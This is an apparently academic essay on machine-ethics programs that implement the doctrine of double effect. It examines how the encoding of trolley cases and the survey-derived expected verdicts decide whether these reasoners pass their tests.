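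The encodings also differ in what kills the man. In the switch case, "advance" kills him, as it does in the story. In the footbridge case, the push makes him "deadOnTrack" before the trolley has moved. Definition 5 deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, and "advance" is not one of them, so in the switch case there is nothing to delete and the man's death passes the means test automatically. If the footbridge encoding followed the same pattern, the push would put a living man on the track and "advance" would kill him. His death would then pass the test too, even with "deadOnTrack" kept as a single fact.

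### Values, goals and endings

The remaining choices can change the verdict on the switch case, which Lindner and colleagues permit with a final value of 4. If Definition 7 used Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's scale, which counts only deaths, pulling the lever would be forbidden for two reasons. The final state, with one death and nothing positive, would total −1 and fail condition 5. The survival of the five would be worth 0, so the goal would include nothing positive and fail condition 2. Both scales are reasonable ways to count deaths, but each works only with the definitions it was written for.

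The threshold matters most when the numbers are close. If pulling the lever kills one person and saves another, Lindner and colleagues' sum is 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low to permit the action. Berreby and colleagues forbid an action on this ground only if it harms more people than it benefits, so their rule would allow it.

Condition 5 also counts every fact in the final state, including those the agent cannot affect. Suppose that pulling the lever would kill five people to save one. The total is 1 − 5 = −4, and the definitions rightly forbid pulling it. If the description also includes ten people having lunch nearby, each worth 1 for being alive, the total rises to 6 and the action becomes permissible. Nobody would include them when encoding a trolley case, where everyone knows which people matter, but a robot that builds its own description from everything its cameras detect might well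 include them.

The wording of the goal can have the same kind of effect. A bystander asked what she is trying to do could truthfully answer "save the five" or "get the trolley onto the side track". If the encoder writes down the second answer, her goal is worth 0 and fails condition 2, so pulling the lever is impermissible under the definitions.

The ending matters because Definition 7 covers only harms that still exist in the final state. If a robot locks a man in a cupboard so that he can't interfere with its work, and lets him out when it has finished, the means test doesn't count his time in the cupboard because he is free at the end. Lindner and colleagues recognise this, and leave it to the modeller to carry such harms into the final state as extra facts if they are to count. They also let the modeller decide whether an action with bad effects is itself bad, because some moral theories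 judge acts without regard to their effects. Their definitions therefore don't explain why pushing is worth −1.

### Labels, crashes and stipulated links

Other groups also had to connect the man's death to the rescue of the five, and they did it in different ways. Pereira and Saptawijaya's footbridge program labels an outcome "i_kill" (intentional killing) if a human stops the trolley and someone dies, and "ni_kill" if an inanimate object stops it. A separate rule then discards every outcome labelled "i_kill".

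Berreby and colleagues object that a program like this already contains its answer. It has been "told" whether the killing fits the moral rule, so it does no reasoning about intention. They add that the designers must write a new program for each case, and that the program does not work out how the action leads to its consequences.

This criticism is fair about the bystander program, which attaches "ni_kill" directly to turning the trolley. It is a little harsh about the other five cases, where the label depends on whether a human or an object stops the trolley. The same pair of rules separates Drop Man from Collapse Bridge, for example, so the designers did not simply type in a verdict for each. But the test is crude, because it doesn't check that the person who stops the trolley is the person who dies. If a volunteer in armour stopped the trolley and survived, while flying debris killed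 a passer-by, the program would label the death an intentional killing.

The criticism applies best where Pereira and Saptawijaya model triple effect, the philosopher Frances Kamm's revision of double effect. Kamm's doctrine sometimes permits an agent to act because a harm will occur, but not in order to make it occur. The program uses different labels for a man already standing on the loop track and a man the agent shoves onto it, and a rule defines the second label as intentional killing. The designers drew the moral distinction themselves when they wrote these labels and the rule.

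As a remedy, Berreby and colleagues propose keeping ethics out of the description of the world and putting moral rules in a separate layer on top. Their world model contains a "crash" event with two effects: the train stops, and the people it hits die. The moral layer classes an event as undesirable if it takes away something that people have a right to, such as their lives, and forbids using one undesirable event to prevent another. Pushing the onlooker leads to a crash that kills him, and this crash prevents a later crash with the five, so the rule forbids the push without needing a label.

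This is an improvement, because the same world model handles both the switch and the push, and the program works out the chain of events. But although the world model contains no moral words, the verdict still depends on how it groups effects into events. It treats the crash as a single event. Suppose an encoder replaces the crash with two events, a collision that stops the train and a death that follows from the collision. The rule that forbade the push no longer applies, because the collision itself takes nobody's life and so isn't undesirable, while the death is undesirable but prevents nothing. The push becomes permissible. Berreby and colleagues could hardly object to separating the two events, since they write that a collision matters only through what it does to the people involved.

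Much the same applies to their view that pushing is neutral in itself. The program infers this without their labelling the push as neutral, because the push's only effect in the model is to change where the onlooker is. If an encoder added to the list Thomson's right not to be toppled off a footbridge, and made the push violate it, the program would infer that the push is bad in itself.

In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier fit the description to the expected answer in the most direct way. They describe the footbridge case with two facts, whether the fat man is alive and whether the five are, and then declare that his death leads to the survival of the five. They make no such declaration about the lone workman in the switch case. Their program doesn't calculate the link in the first case or its absence in the second, so its test of whether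 a death is a means only repeats what the designers wrote.

Their notation also makes the declaration stronger than the story supports. It means that the man's death leads to the survival of the five in all possible futures, but if he died of a heart attack on the bridge, his death would not protect them. Bonnemains and colleagues explain the link by saying that the five are alive because the man "is pushed", which is true, but the formula mentions only his death. They have no fact for his position, so they can attach the link only to his death.

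They also side with Lindner and colleagues, against Berreby and colleagues, in assuming that pushing is bad in itself.

### The designers' own list, and the case for formal models

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, are unusually open about how much depends on the designer. They point out that people choose and calibrate a machine's sensors, decide how to interpret the data, and select which facts matter. The designer also decides which facts are positive or negative, which decisions are bad in themselves, whose interests count, and which harms are proportionate to which benefits. Their program ranks any fact about human lives above any fact about goods, regardless of the amounts, and they admit this could lead to questionable conclusions.

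They show how much these choices matter with a dilemma about a military drone. The drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile and be destroyed, or carry on to destroy the launcher and let the civilians be harmed.

The program forbids the drone to block the missile because it counts the drone's destruction as a negative fact and as the means of saving the civilians. This raises the same closeness problem as the fat man case. The drone only has to be in the missile's way, and if it were tough enough to survive the impact, the civilians would be just as safe. An encoder could therefore treat its destruction as a side effect and get the opposite verdict. Giving the loss of a machine no moral weight would also reverse the verdict.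 Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether a machine shouldn't be expected to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the program compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. One method requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit. The designers assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, so the action passes. The other method requires each benefit to have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. The action fails because the listed benefits include keeping the drone undamaged, and harm to civilians is not proportionate to that. Under this second method, someone encoding the case could make the action permissible by leaving out the undamaged drone and the completed mission and listing only the saved factory as a benefit.

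Bonnemains and colleagues argue that the work is still useful because a formal model lets people identify the subjective parts of a moral judgement and locate them more precisely. This is the best defence of the approach, and it is a good one. Every formal model leaves things out. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand has to decide which loads to include, and the calculation is still useful. Philosophers who say in plain English that the pusher uses the man's death as a means also combine his death with his position, but it is much harder to see where they do it. Lindner and colleagues wrote the combination out as "deadOnTrack", so a reader can split it and see what changes.

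The comparison with engineering is limited, because an engineer can test a choice of loads against bridges that have stood or fallen, while an encoder deciding whether "deadOnTrack" should be one fact or two can check only the expected verdict. If the encoder chooses the encoding to fit that verdict, a match with the verdict is no longer evidence for the definitions.

It would help if the designers fixed the rules for encoding before looking at the cases, and if the encoders did not know the expected verdicts. Bonnemains and colleagues already have one such rule, to include only facts whose values the agent's decision changes. That rule would keep the ten people having lunch out of the sum, but it wouldn't settle whether the man's death and his position on the track are one fact or two, because the push changes both.

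## Where do the textbook verdicts come from, and how firm are they?

Most of the expected verdicts in trolley suites began as the opinions of a few philosophers. Foot and Thomson presented their cases with answers they expected readers to share. Anyone who fits an encoding to these verdicts is trusting that they are right.

Philosophers still disagree about the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three camps. Some writers, including Mikhail, take the pair of verdicts as proof that people implicitly distinguish means from side effects. Others think that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley. Thomson joined this camp in 2008. It also includes defenders of double effect such as Elizabeth Anscombe, who held an absolute version of the doctrine and denied that it permits turning the trolley. A third camp takes no side on whether turning the trolley is permissible,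 but denies that double effect could explain why it would be.

If Anscombe is right, meeting every condition of double effect removes one objection to an act, but the act may still be wrong. A program that returns "permissible" whenever an act meets them all could therefore give the wrong verdict.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers what one ought to do in the switch and footbridge cases. About 63 percent favoured throwing the switch and 13 percent opposed it. In the footbridge case, 56 percent opposed pushing and 22 percent favoured it. The rest gave some other answer. Both textbook verdicts have clear majorities but fall well short of consensus.

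### What the surveys measured

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that double effect "rises above" debates about which ethical theory is best, partly because experiments have found that ordinary people's judgements reflect it. They cite two studies, both of which recruited volunteers through a Harvard website called the Moral Sense Test.

For the larger one, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected answers from about 5,000 people. Each person read three dilemmas and a control question, and said whether the act in each was morally permissible. To stop earlier cases from influencing later ones, the researchers calculated their main percentages from the first dilemma each person saw. The results for the four cases they analysed were:

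- Denise, a passenger, turns a runaway train onto a side track where it kills one person: 89 percent said this was permissible.
- Oscar throws a switch that sends the train into a heavy object, killing a man who is standing in front of it: 72 percent.
- Ned throws a switch that sends the train into a heavy man, whose body slows it down: 56 percent.
- Frank shoves a large man off a footbridge into the train's path: 11 percent.

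The volunteers came from 120 countries, but 2,218 of the 2,646 people who judged Denise or Frank first were from the United States. Every group that was large enough to test permitted Denise's act more often than Frank's. The levels varied more: 21 percent of people under 20 allowed the shove, against 6 percent of people in their fifties. (The printed table also has 90 percent of men allowing it, which must be a misprint for 9, given the overall total.)

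The gap between Denise and Frank is 78 percentage points, but double effect can't explain all of it. Hauser and colleagues point out that Frank also touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. They wrote the Ned and Oscar cases to remove those differences, leaving only whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and the gap fell to 16 points. Nearly every reasoner therefore has to pass the pair of cases with the largest gap, which is also the pair where the gap has the most possible causes.

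In the other study, *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006), 332 people rated 30 dilemmas on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Six pairs of dilemmas tested the means distinction. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow a boxcar. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. People rated Evan's act half a point worse than Dennis's. In all six pairs, they rated harm used as a means worse than harm caused as a side effect, as double effect predicts. The gaps ranged from 0.24 to 1.12 points and averaged just under half a point. In the same boxcar story, people rated pushing the man by hand more than a full point worse than dropping him with a lever.

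This is decent evidence that the distinction affects people's judgements, but we can't read verdicts from it, because Cushman and colleagues published the gap between the ratings in each pair and not the ratings themselves. A gap of half a point might separate 4.2 from 3.7, with one on each side of "permissible", or 2.5 from 2.0, with both acts well on the forbidden side.

Both teams also asked people to explain their answers. When respondents had rated a harmful action worse than a harmful omission, 81 percent of their explanations could account for the difference. When they had rated harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect, only 32 percent could, and in 17 percent people denied any moral difference between the two cases they had rated differently. Hauser and colleagues collected 23 usable explanations for Ned and Oscar, of which three were adequate.

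This matters because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want machines to both make and justify decisions in human-like ways. A program that outputs "the harm was a means" offers a justification that most of these respondents could not produce. That justification may still be good, but the surveys support only the pattern of answers, not the explanation for it.

### One case with two expected verdicts

Ned's case is essentially Loop Track, which Pereira and Saptawijaya expected their program to call impermissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat the same act as one that most people permit, so a program that passed one group's test would fail the other's. Pereira and Saptawijaya took their answer from Mikhail's survey summary, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took theirs from the 2007 study he co-wrote.

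Neither group misread its source. Hauser and colleagues claimed only that people permit Ned's act less often than Oscar's, and their figures of 56 percent for Ned and 72 percent for Oscar support this. The claim would have been just as true at 26 and 42 percent. But a trolley suite needs a verdict of permissible or impermissible for each case. By simple majority, Ned's act is permissible. The plain doctrine of double effect forbids it, so by that standard the doctrine gets his case wrong, and a program that implements it faithfully should lose a point.

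### The order holds and the levels move

The largest later study comes from the Moral Machine, a website for studying the ethics of self-driving cars. The site also had a "Classic" mode with the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the choices of 70,000 people who used this mode between June 2017 and March 2019. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case.

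| Case | Role of the one death | Hauser and colleagues: act is permissible | Awad and colleagues: chose the sacrifice (country average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | 89% | 81% |
| Man in front of heavy object | Side effect | 72% | Not asked |
| Loop | Means | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | Means | 11% | 51% |

Awad and colleagues also describe an earlier project, Many Labs 2, that put the three cases to people in 19 countries. Approval was higher for the switch than for the loop by a statistically significant margin in only 11 of them, and in two countries with small samples it was slightly lower. Approval was significantly higher for the loop than for the footbridge in 16. The ranking therefore looks solid, although the difference between the switch and the loop is so small that detecting it takes a large sample.

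However, support for pushing the man is more than four times as high in the right-hand column as in the left. Part of this difference must come from the question, because Hauser and colleagues asked whether the shove was permissible, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine saw two pictures and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Part may come from the sample, since about a third of the visitors were young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-style sacrifices has been rising for decades and has reached 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990.

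Whatever the causes, a country average of 51 percent makes it hard to justify the verdict "impermissible" by majority vote. Answers to the footbridge case also varied a lot between countries, so the majority approved the sacrifice in some countries and rejected it in others. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice the one person, and China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia.

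Awad and colleagues found that willingness to sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67 across the 23 countries with data. They suggest this is because people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. If that is right, some of the variation in these answers has more to do with concern for reputation than with the dilemmas themselves.

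A 2022 study by Bence Bago and colleagues bears more directly on double effect. Its experiments, run in 45 countries, varied whether the agent used personal force and whether the harm was intended. Personal force affected people's judgments in every group of countries. The evidence that intention changes the size of that effect was clear in the Western group but inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern groups.

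### Does the order of presentation matter?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the participants' choices in the 2007 study adhered to double effect "no matter what the order in which the dilemmas were presented". This claim has some support for Denise and Frank, because Hauser and colleagues report that people widely shared those two judgements whatever the order. The same paper contains the evidence that the claim is wrong for Ned and Oscar.

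When different people judged the two cases, each seeing one of them first, the share who permitted Oscar's act was 16 points higher than the share who permitted Ned's. If people had answered their second case as they would have answered it fresh, at least 16 percent of those who saw both would have permitted Oscar's act and forbidden Ned's. Only 5.8 percent judged the two cases differently in any way within one session, so seeing one case must have changed the answer to the other for at least about a tenth of respondents. Hauser and colleagues think people repeated their first answer because the two stories were so similar.

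An average of 20 weeks later, they went back to people who had seen only one of the two cases and had given the answer that double effect predicts for it. Of the 207 who replied, 33 percent now gave the full double-effect pattern, permitting Oscar and forbidding Ned. The share was this low even though the group had been selected for having already given one of the pattern's two answers.

Philosophical training doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found that the order of the cases shifted professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also changed how many philosophers later endorsed the general principle behind the cases. In a 2015 follow-up, making philosophers wait and think about other versions of the case did not shrink the effect.

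In *Playing with Trolleys*, Kelman and Kreps found that people's intuition in favour of diverting the trolley is weaker than their intuition against pushing someone, and that they revise it more readily. When answers to the two cases converged, they tended to converge on the view that sacrificing one person for several is wrong in both. To look useful, then, a reasoner must reach the less stable of the two verdicts, that diverting the trolley is permissible.

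The options available to the agent may also matter. *To push or not to push* (2015), a philosophy blog post, puts support for pushing at between 11 and 18 percent across earlier studies, but notes that those studies at least imply that the agent has only two choices. Its own version of the story has five choices. Somebody who calls pushing permissible when the only alternative is five deaths might not say the same if the agent could also shout a warning.

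### What gets lost between 56 percent and "permissible"

A trolley suite records a one-word verdict for each case. Denise, Oscar and Ned are all labelled "permissible", although the share of respondents who judged them so was 89, 72 and 56 percent respectively, and an error on any of them counts the same.

In the four cases from 2007, a program that follows the plain doctrine forbids Ned's act, while one that copies the majority permits it. Against majority verdicts, the first scores three out of four and the second scores four out of four. Their average agreement with a randomly chosen respondent differs by only three percentage points. The first agrees 89, 89, 44 and 72 percent of the time, for an average of 73.5 percent. The second agrees 56 percent of the time on Ned and matches the first on the other cases, so it averages 76.5 percent and still disagrees with nearly one answer in four.

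A program that forbade Denise's act would get the same score as one that forbade Ned's. But the first program would contradict nine respondents in ten and has probably got something badly wrong, while the second has taken the minority side of a close question.

A yes-or-no answer also can't separate acts that people merely allow from acts they would demand. Cushman and colleagues' scale could, because it ran from forbidden to obligatory. The distinction may not matter much for a bystander, but it could matter more than anything else in the test for a machine that somebody has put in charge of a switch.

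### Robots in place of people

Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar are all human. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention a 2015 experiment in which Bertram Malle and colleagues described a dilemma of this kind with either a human or a robot as the agent, and asked outsiders to judge what the agent did or failed to do. People expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the good of several, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

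Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that robots need a rigorous model of double effect. They may be right, but the result also undercuts the verdicts they test their own model against, since these came from people judging two humans, Denise and Frank. None of the five published projects took its expected verdicts from judgements about a robot.

If people think a robot ought to throw the switch, then calling the act "permissible" is too weak. A robot that always stood by would never perform an act that double effect forbids, but it would receive the blame that Malle and colleagues measured. HERA would produce no double-effect verdict on the robot's inaction.

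### Is a majority intuition evidence of what is right?

Better surveys could fix many of these problems for a designer who only wants to match what people think. A designer who wants the program's verdicts to be correct also needs a reason to treat people's intuitions as evidence.

The usual defence of relying on intuitions is reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People start from judgements they have made with some care and look for principles that would account for them. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, they can revise either, and they continue until the two fit. On this view, intuitions about cases count as evidence, although any one of them may be mistaken.

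The defence is reasonable, but it covers less of the existing practice than it might seem to, partly because it calls for considered judgements. Hauser and colleagues discarded answers that took less than four seconds, but this checks little more than whether people had read the story. There are signs that reflection would change some answers. One of Cushman and colleagues' respondents had rated pushing a man worse than pulling a line and, when asked why, wrote, "that view is hard to justify now".

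Reflective equilibrium also requires that either the principles or the verdicts can be revised when they conflict. In the published tests, researchers revise only the principles. Pereira and Saptawijaya, for example, changed their program to fit a rock case. Because the tests treat the verdicts as fixed, the question of whether the verdict should change instead doesn't come up.

The debunking reply is that some intuitions have causes that make them poor evidence. Its best-known advocates are the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. Dale and Gawronski set out Greene's argument in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. He argues that judgements against sacrificing one person respond strongly to personal force, meaning whether the force on the victim comes from the agent's own muscles, and that this factor is morally irrelevant. He concludes that those judgements are at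 least somewhat unreliable, and that people should put more trust in judgements based on consequences when a problem is unfamiliar.

The objection most often made to Greene is empirical. His argument grew out of a theory that two separate mental processes produce the two kinds of judgement, and Dale and Gawronski note that many cognitive scientists have rejected that theory. The philosopher Selim Berker, whose 2009 article Sinhababu (2013) cites, raised a different difficulty. No brain scan shows that personal force is morally irrelevant. That premise is itself a moral intuition, and someone who distrusts intuitions needs a reason to trust this one. (It is a fairly safe one, to be fair. Few people would defend the principle that killing is worse when it takes more muscle.)

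Personal force can't explain a difference between the Ned and Oscar cases, however, since both men throw a switch. To challenge double effect itself, the debunker needs an argument about the distinction between means and side effects, and psychology offers one. Cushman and Young (2011) found that this distinction also shapes non-moral judgements, and they present evidence that it influences moral judgements through these non-moral ones. Cushman (2014) reviewed the rival theories and concluded that most of them treat the double-effect pattern as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, which may give philosophers some reason to question its moral importance. Sinhababu also uses experimental results to argue against the doctrine.

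If the pattern would have appeared whether or not the distinction mattered morally, finding it in 5,000 people, or 70,000, is little evidence that the distinction does matter. A by-product can still be correct, but this argument removes one source of support for double effect. The doctrine must then rest on direct arguments, such as Quinn's claim about deliberately involving people in one's plans. System builders who cite the surveys have mostly not given such arguments.

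Some would drop human intuitions as the target altogether. Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, argues that moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should work on that problem directly instead of simulating the psychology. He would judge an algorithm by how well it solves the problem, and he draws on Rawls to argue for a "maximin" principle, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A designer who followed Leben could ignore surveys about the footbridge case but would need to be confident that the purpose of morality is cooperation, which philosophers disagree about at least as much as they do about the switch case.

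## Would other principles pass the same tests, and what happens when a case comes out wrong?

A designer who rejects Leben's advice and keeps the textbook verdicts as the target has a different problem, which is that double effect is far from the only principle that produces them. Three simpler rules do it too, if we assume that each one permits whatever it doesn't forbid, so long as the action saves more people than it kills:

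- Never push anyone.
- Never harm anyone by personal force.
- Redirect an existing threat if you like, but never create a new one.

The rule about threats, the ban on pushing, and the ban on personal force all permit flipping the switch and forbid the footbridge push. The rule about threats is respectable, and Thomson defended a more careful version of it in 1985. But the ban on pushing is silly, since it would stop a parent from shoving a child out of the way of a car.

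Testers need other cases to tell the four principles apart. In the trapdoor case, the agent opens a trapdoor under the man on the footbridge, and his body stops the trolley. In the collision case, the agent must run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will turn the trolley, and will knock a man off the bridge on the way. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the man on it stops the trolley from reaching them.

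| Principle | Switch | Footbridge | Trapdoor | Collision | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| No pushing | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| No harm by personal force | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Redirect threats, never create them | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

(The ban on pushing permits the collision only because running into someone isn't literally a push.)

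### Why two cases separate so little

Two yes-or-no cases allow only four patterns of answers: permit both, forbid both, permit only the switch, or permit only the push. A program that guessed at random would match the textbook pattern (permit only the switch) one time in four. A principle can also match it by forbidding any one feature found only in the footbridge case, such as touching the victim, using muscle power, creating a new threat or needing the victim's body.

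Adding more cases of the same kind helps less than their number suggests. Ten switch stories and ten pushing stories allow 2²⁰ patterns of answers, just over a million. But a principle that treats all the switches alike and all the pushes alike can produce only four of those patterns, so testers learn no more from its twenty correct answers than they did from two. The trapdoor and collision cases are much more useful because, although they also allow only four patterns, each of the four principles produces a different one.

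The six cases that Pereira and Saptawijaya used are a better test than the usual pair, because each of the three rival rules gets two of them wrong. The bans on pushing and on personal force both permit Loop Track and Drop Man, which is the trapdoor case under another name. The rule about threats permits Loop Track and forbids Collapse Bridge. This is evidence for double effect over these rivals, but it depends heavily on one disputed verdict. If Loop Track counts as permissible, as a majority judged the matching case in the 2007 survey, then double effect drops from six correct verdicts to five, the three rivals rise from four to five, and the cases no longer distinguish between the rules.

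Even a program that only counted expected deaths could pass the switch and footbridge cases. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to the switch working and a lower probability, *p*, to a man's body stopping the trolley. Pushing the man kills one person for certain and saves five with probability *p*, so the expected gain is 5*p* − 1 lives. If *p* is below 0.2, the program forbids the push, even though it has no concept of means or intention.

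More serious rivals have also been formalized. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) forbids an action if it uses someone as a means without considering them in its end, or if its end affects someone negatively. The man on the footbridge is a means to a rescue that does nothing for him, so the push fails. The switch passes, as long as the lone workman counts as someone the plan affects but doesn't use. This rule is sometimes more permissive than double effect, which strictly speaking never allows a harmful means, but neither standard case shows this difference.

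### What personal force does to people's judgements

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested which features of the footbridge case people respond to. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one version of the story. The agent, Joe, pushed the man by hand, pushed him with a pole, opened a trapdoor while standing next to him, or opened it from a distance. Between 72 and 160 people rated each version on a nine-point scale.

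Distance made no detectable difference, and neither did touching the man rather than using the pole. Personal force did matter, as people rated pushing him with the pole 0.40 standard deviations worse than opening the trapdoor from the same distance. Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force explained the effect that the 2006 study had attributed to physical contact.

They repeated the comparison with a story about a speedboat that can reach five drowning swimmers only if it gets rid of a passenger who can't swim. On a scale where 4 meant permissible, pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing him with an oar scored 2.33. Accelerating so that he fell off the back scored 3.3. Removing the force made the judgement less severe, but the average was still on the forbidden side.

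The researchers also asked people how likely Joe's plan was to work in real life. Those who expected it to go worse than it does in the story rated it as less acceptable, which gives the expected-deaths explanation some support. But the effect of personal force remained after they adjusted for these doubts.

The next experiment varied force and intention separately. It used the loop case, the loop case with a heavy weight behind the man, the collision case, and a variant of the collision case in which Joe has to push the man out of his way to reach the switch. The 366 participants rated the first three about equally and the push clearly worse. When Joe only threw a switch, it made no significant difference whether the man's body or the weight stopped the trolley.

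The push variant is awkward for a double-effect reasoner. Greene and colleagues count its harm as intended, because pushing the man is a separate movement that the plan needs. But under Thomson's vanishing-person test the harm is not a means, because Joe could have reached the switch unobstructed if the man had never been there. The means test in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program would give the same result, provided the encoding lets Joe reach the switch when nobody is in his way. So the program would probably permit the act that people liked least of the four.

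Finally, Greene and colleagues went back to 19 dilemmas from the 2006 study and published the average ratings for each type, on the same scale as the speedboat story:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

These numbers fit double effect better. Both kinds of side-effect harm average above 4 and both kinds of harm as a means average below it, so the split falls where the doctrine would draw the line. The results count against the simple ban on personal force, since force didn't make side-effect harms seem any worse. But force more than doubled the gap between side effects and means, from 0.67 to 1.61. Each average covers only three to six dilemmas, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

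People therefore seem to respond to a combination of force and intention. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which tested a larger set of dilemmas, found that participants were also more willing to sacrifice someone when their own lives were at stake or when the victim would have died anyway. Neither factor differs between the switch and footbridge cases.

None of the published double-effect encodings records whose muscles supply the force. The closest is the value of −1 that Lindner and colleagues gave to pushing, and that value is in effect the silliest rule in the table.

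### Does double effect explain the verdicts at all?

Some philosophers think that double effect would not explain the trolley verdicts even if it matched every one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one version of this doubt to Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre. Double effect permits a side-effect harm only when there is a good enough reason for it, but doesn't specify what counts as good enough. Once someone specifies that for a particular kind of case, the critics argue, the more specific principle explains the verdicts without double effect.

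Customary humanitarian law requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to warn them of the attack unless circumstances don't permit it. A tactical bomber who did neither could still satisfy the four traditional conditions of double effect. When tactical bombing is acceptable, it is mostly because of rules like these.

T. M. Scanlon objects that an agent's intentions matter for judging how well the agent reasoned, but don't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. In an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's paper, two self-driving cars each hit a dog to spare a human, but one of them likes killing dogs. On Scanlon's view, both cars act permissibly, though the one that likes killing dogs has something wrong with its reasons. A reasoner built on his view could leave the agent's goal out of its inputs.

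Defenders can reply to both objections that the doctrine never treated being unintended as enough to make a harm permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that idea among the common misreadings of the doctrine. Double effect could be one part of the explanation, with other principles supplying the rest. I think this reply is correct, but it creates a problem for machine ethics, because a program that contains only double effect lacks some of what it needs to return "permissible".

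*Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* replies to Scanlon by restating the doctrine as a claim about benefits instead of the agent's intentions. Benefits count less in an action's favour, or not at all, if they come at other people's expense. On this reading the push is wrong because the five would be saved by what happens to the man, whatever the person pushing intends. This suits programs rather well, since their tests for whether a harm is a means mostly check causation. But it makes the loop case harder, because there too the five survive only thanks to what happens to one man.

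### The loop case and triple effect

Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, describes the loop as two tracks that join at the far end. If the side track were empty, turning the trolley onto it would not save the five, because the trolley would go round the loop and hit them from the other direction.

Turning the trolley saves the five only by harming the man on the side track, so double effect forbids it, just as it forbids the footbridge push. Yet Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, says that most moral philosophers find turning the trolley permissible in this case. Thomson argued that a few extra metres of track behind the man can't make a large moral difference, so if the bystander may turn the trolley when the side track is a dead end, she may also turn it when the track curves back.

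A defender of double effect who accepts this verdict has to change the doctrine. Frances Kamm does this with her doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes doing something *in order to* bring about an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. In her example, a host wants to give a party for fun but wouldn't do it if she had to clean up alone. She gives the party because she knows her guests will feel obliged to help, but making them feel obliged isn't her aim.

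Applied to the loop, the argument goes like this:

1. The trolley is heading straight for the five, and the bystander turns it to remove that threat.
2. Turning it creates a new problem, since the trolley would come round the loop and kill them anyway.
3. The man on the side track will stop it, so the new problem takes care of itself.
4. The bystander therefore turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

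Triple effect still forbids acting in order to cause a harm, so it forbids the footbridge push. It also forbids a variant in which the looped side track is empty and the bystander, after turning the trolley, shoves a man onto it, because the shove's only purpose is to get him hit.

Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, objects that Kamm's distinction, even if sound, doesn't seem to apply to the loop, and that it may not matter morally. Otsuka also criticizes Kamm.

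There is reason to doubt that the distinction applies. The party is fun whether or not anyone helps with the dishes, so it achieves one of the host's goals by itself. Turning the trolley onto a loop only gives the five a few more seconds of life unless the collision stops it. If the bystander's goal is for the five to survive, the collision looks like part of her plan rather than a lucky consequence of it. Kamm can reply that the bystander takes no extra step to make the collision happen, but the person who opens the trapdoor also takes only one step.

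### How the programmers adopted it

Two of the groups behind double-effect reasoners took up Kamm's doctrine, and they ended up with different principles.

Pereira and Saptawijaya changed one line of their program so that it discards outcomes labeled "placing_hitting" instead of those labeled "i_kill". They ran the new version on a loop that may or may not already have a man on it. The program threw the switch if a man was there. If the loop was empty, it let the trolley run on rather than shove someone into its path. Kamm's doctrine requires both results.

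The label "placing_hitting" exists only in this loop model. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's footbridge model, the push has the label "i_kill", which doesn't appear in the new line. They state that triple effect forbids the push, as it should, but the rule as printed would allow it. They don't report running the rule on any of the other cases.

They also write that their results comply with what most people answered in experiments, but that can't be true of both versions of the loop. Their survey summary lists the loop as impermissible, which fits the double-effect runs but not the triple-effect run, where it is permitted. In 2012 Han and colleagues, from the same group, again listed the loop as impermissible. With both principles available, the group could have matched either survey result.

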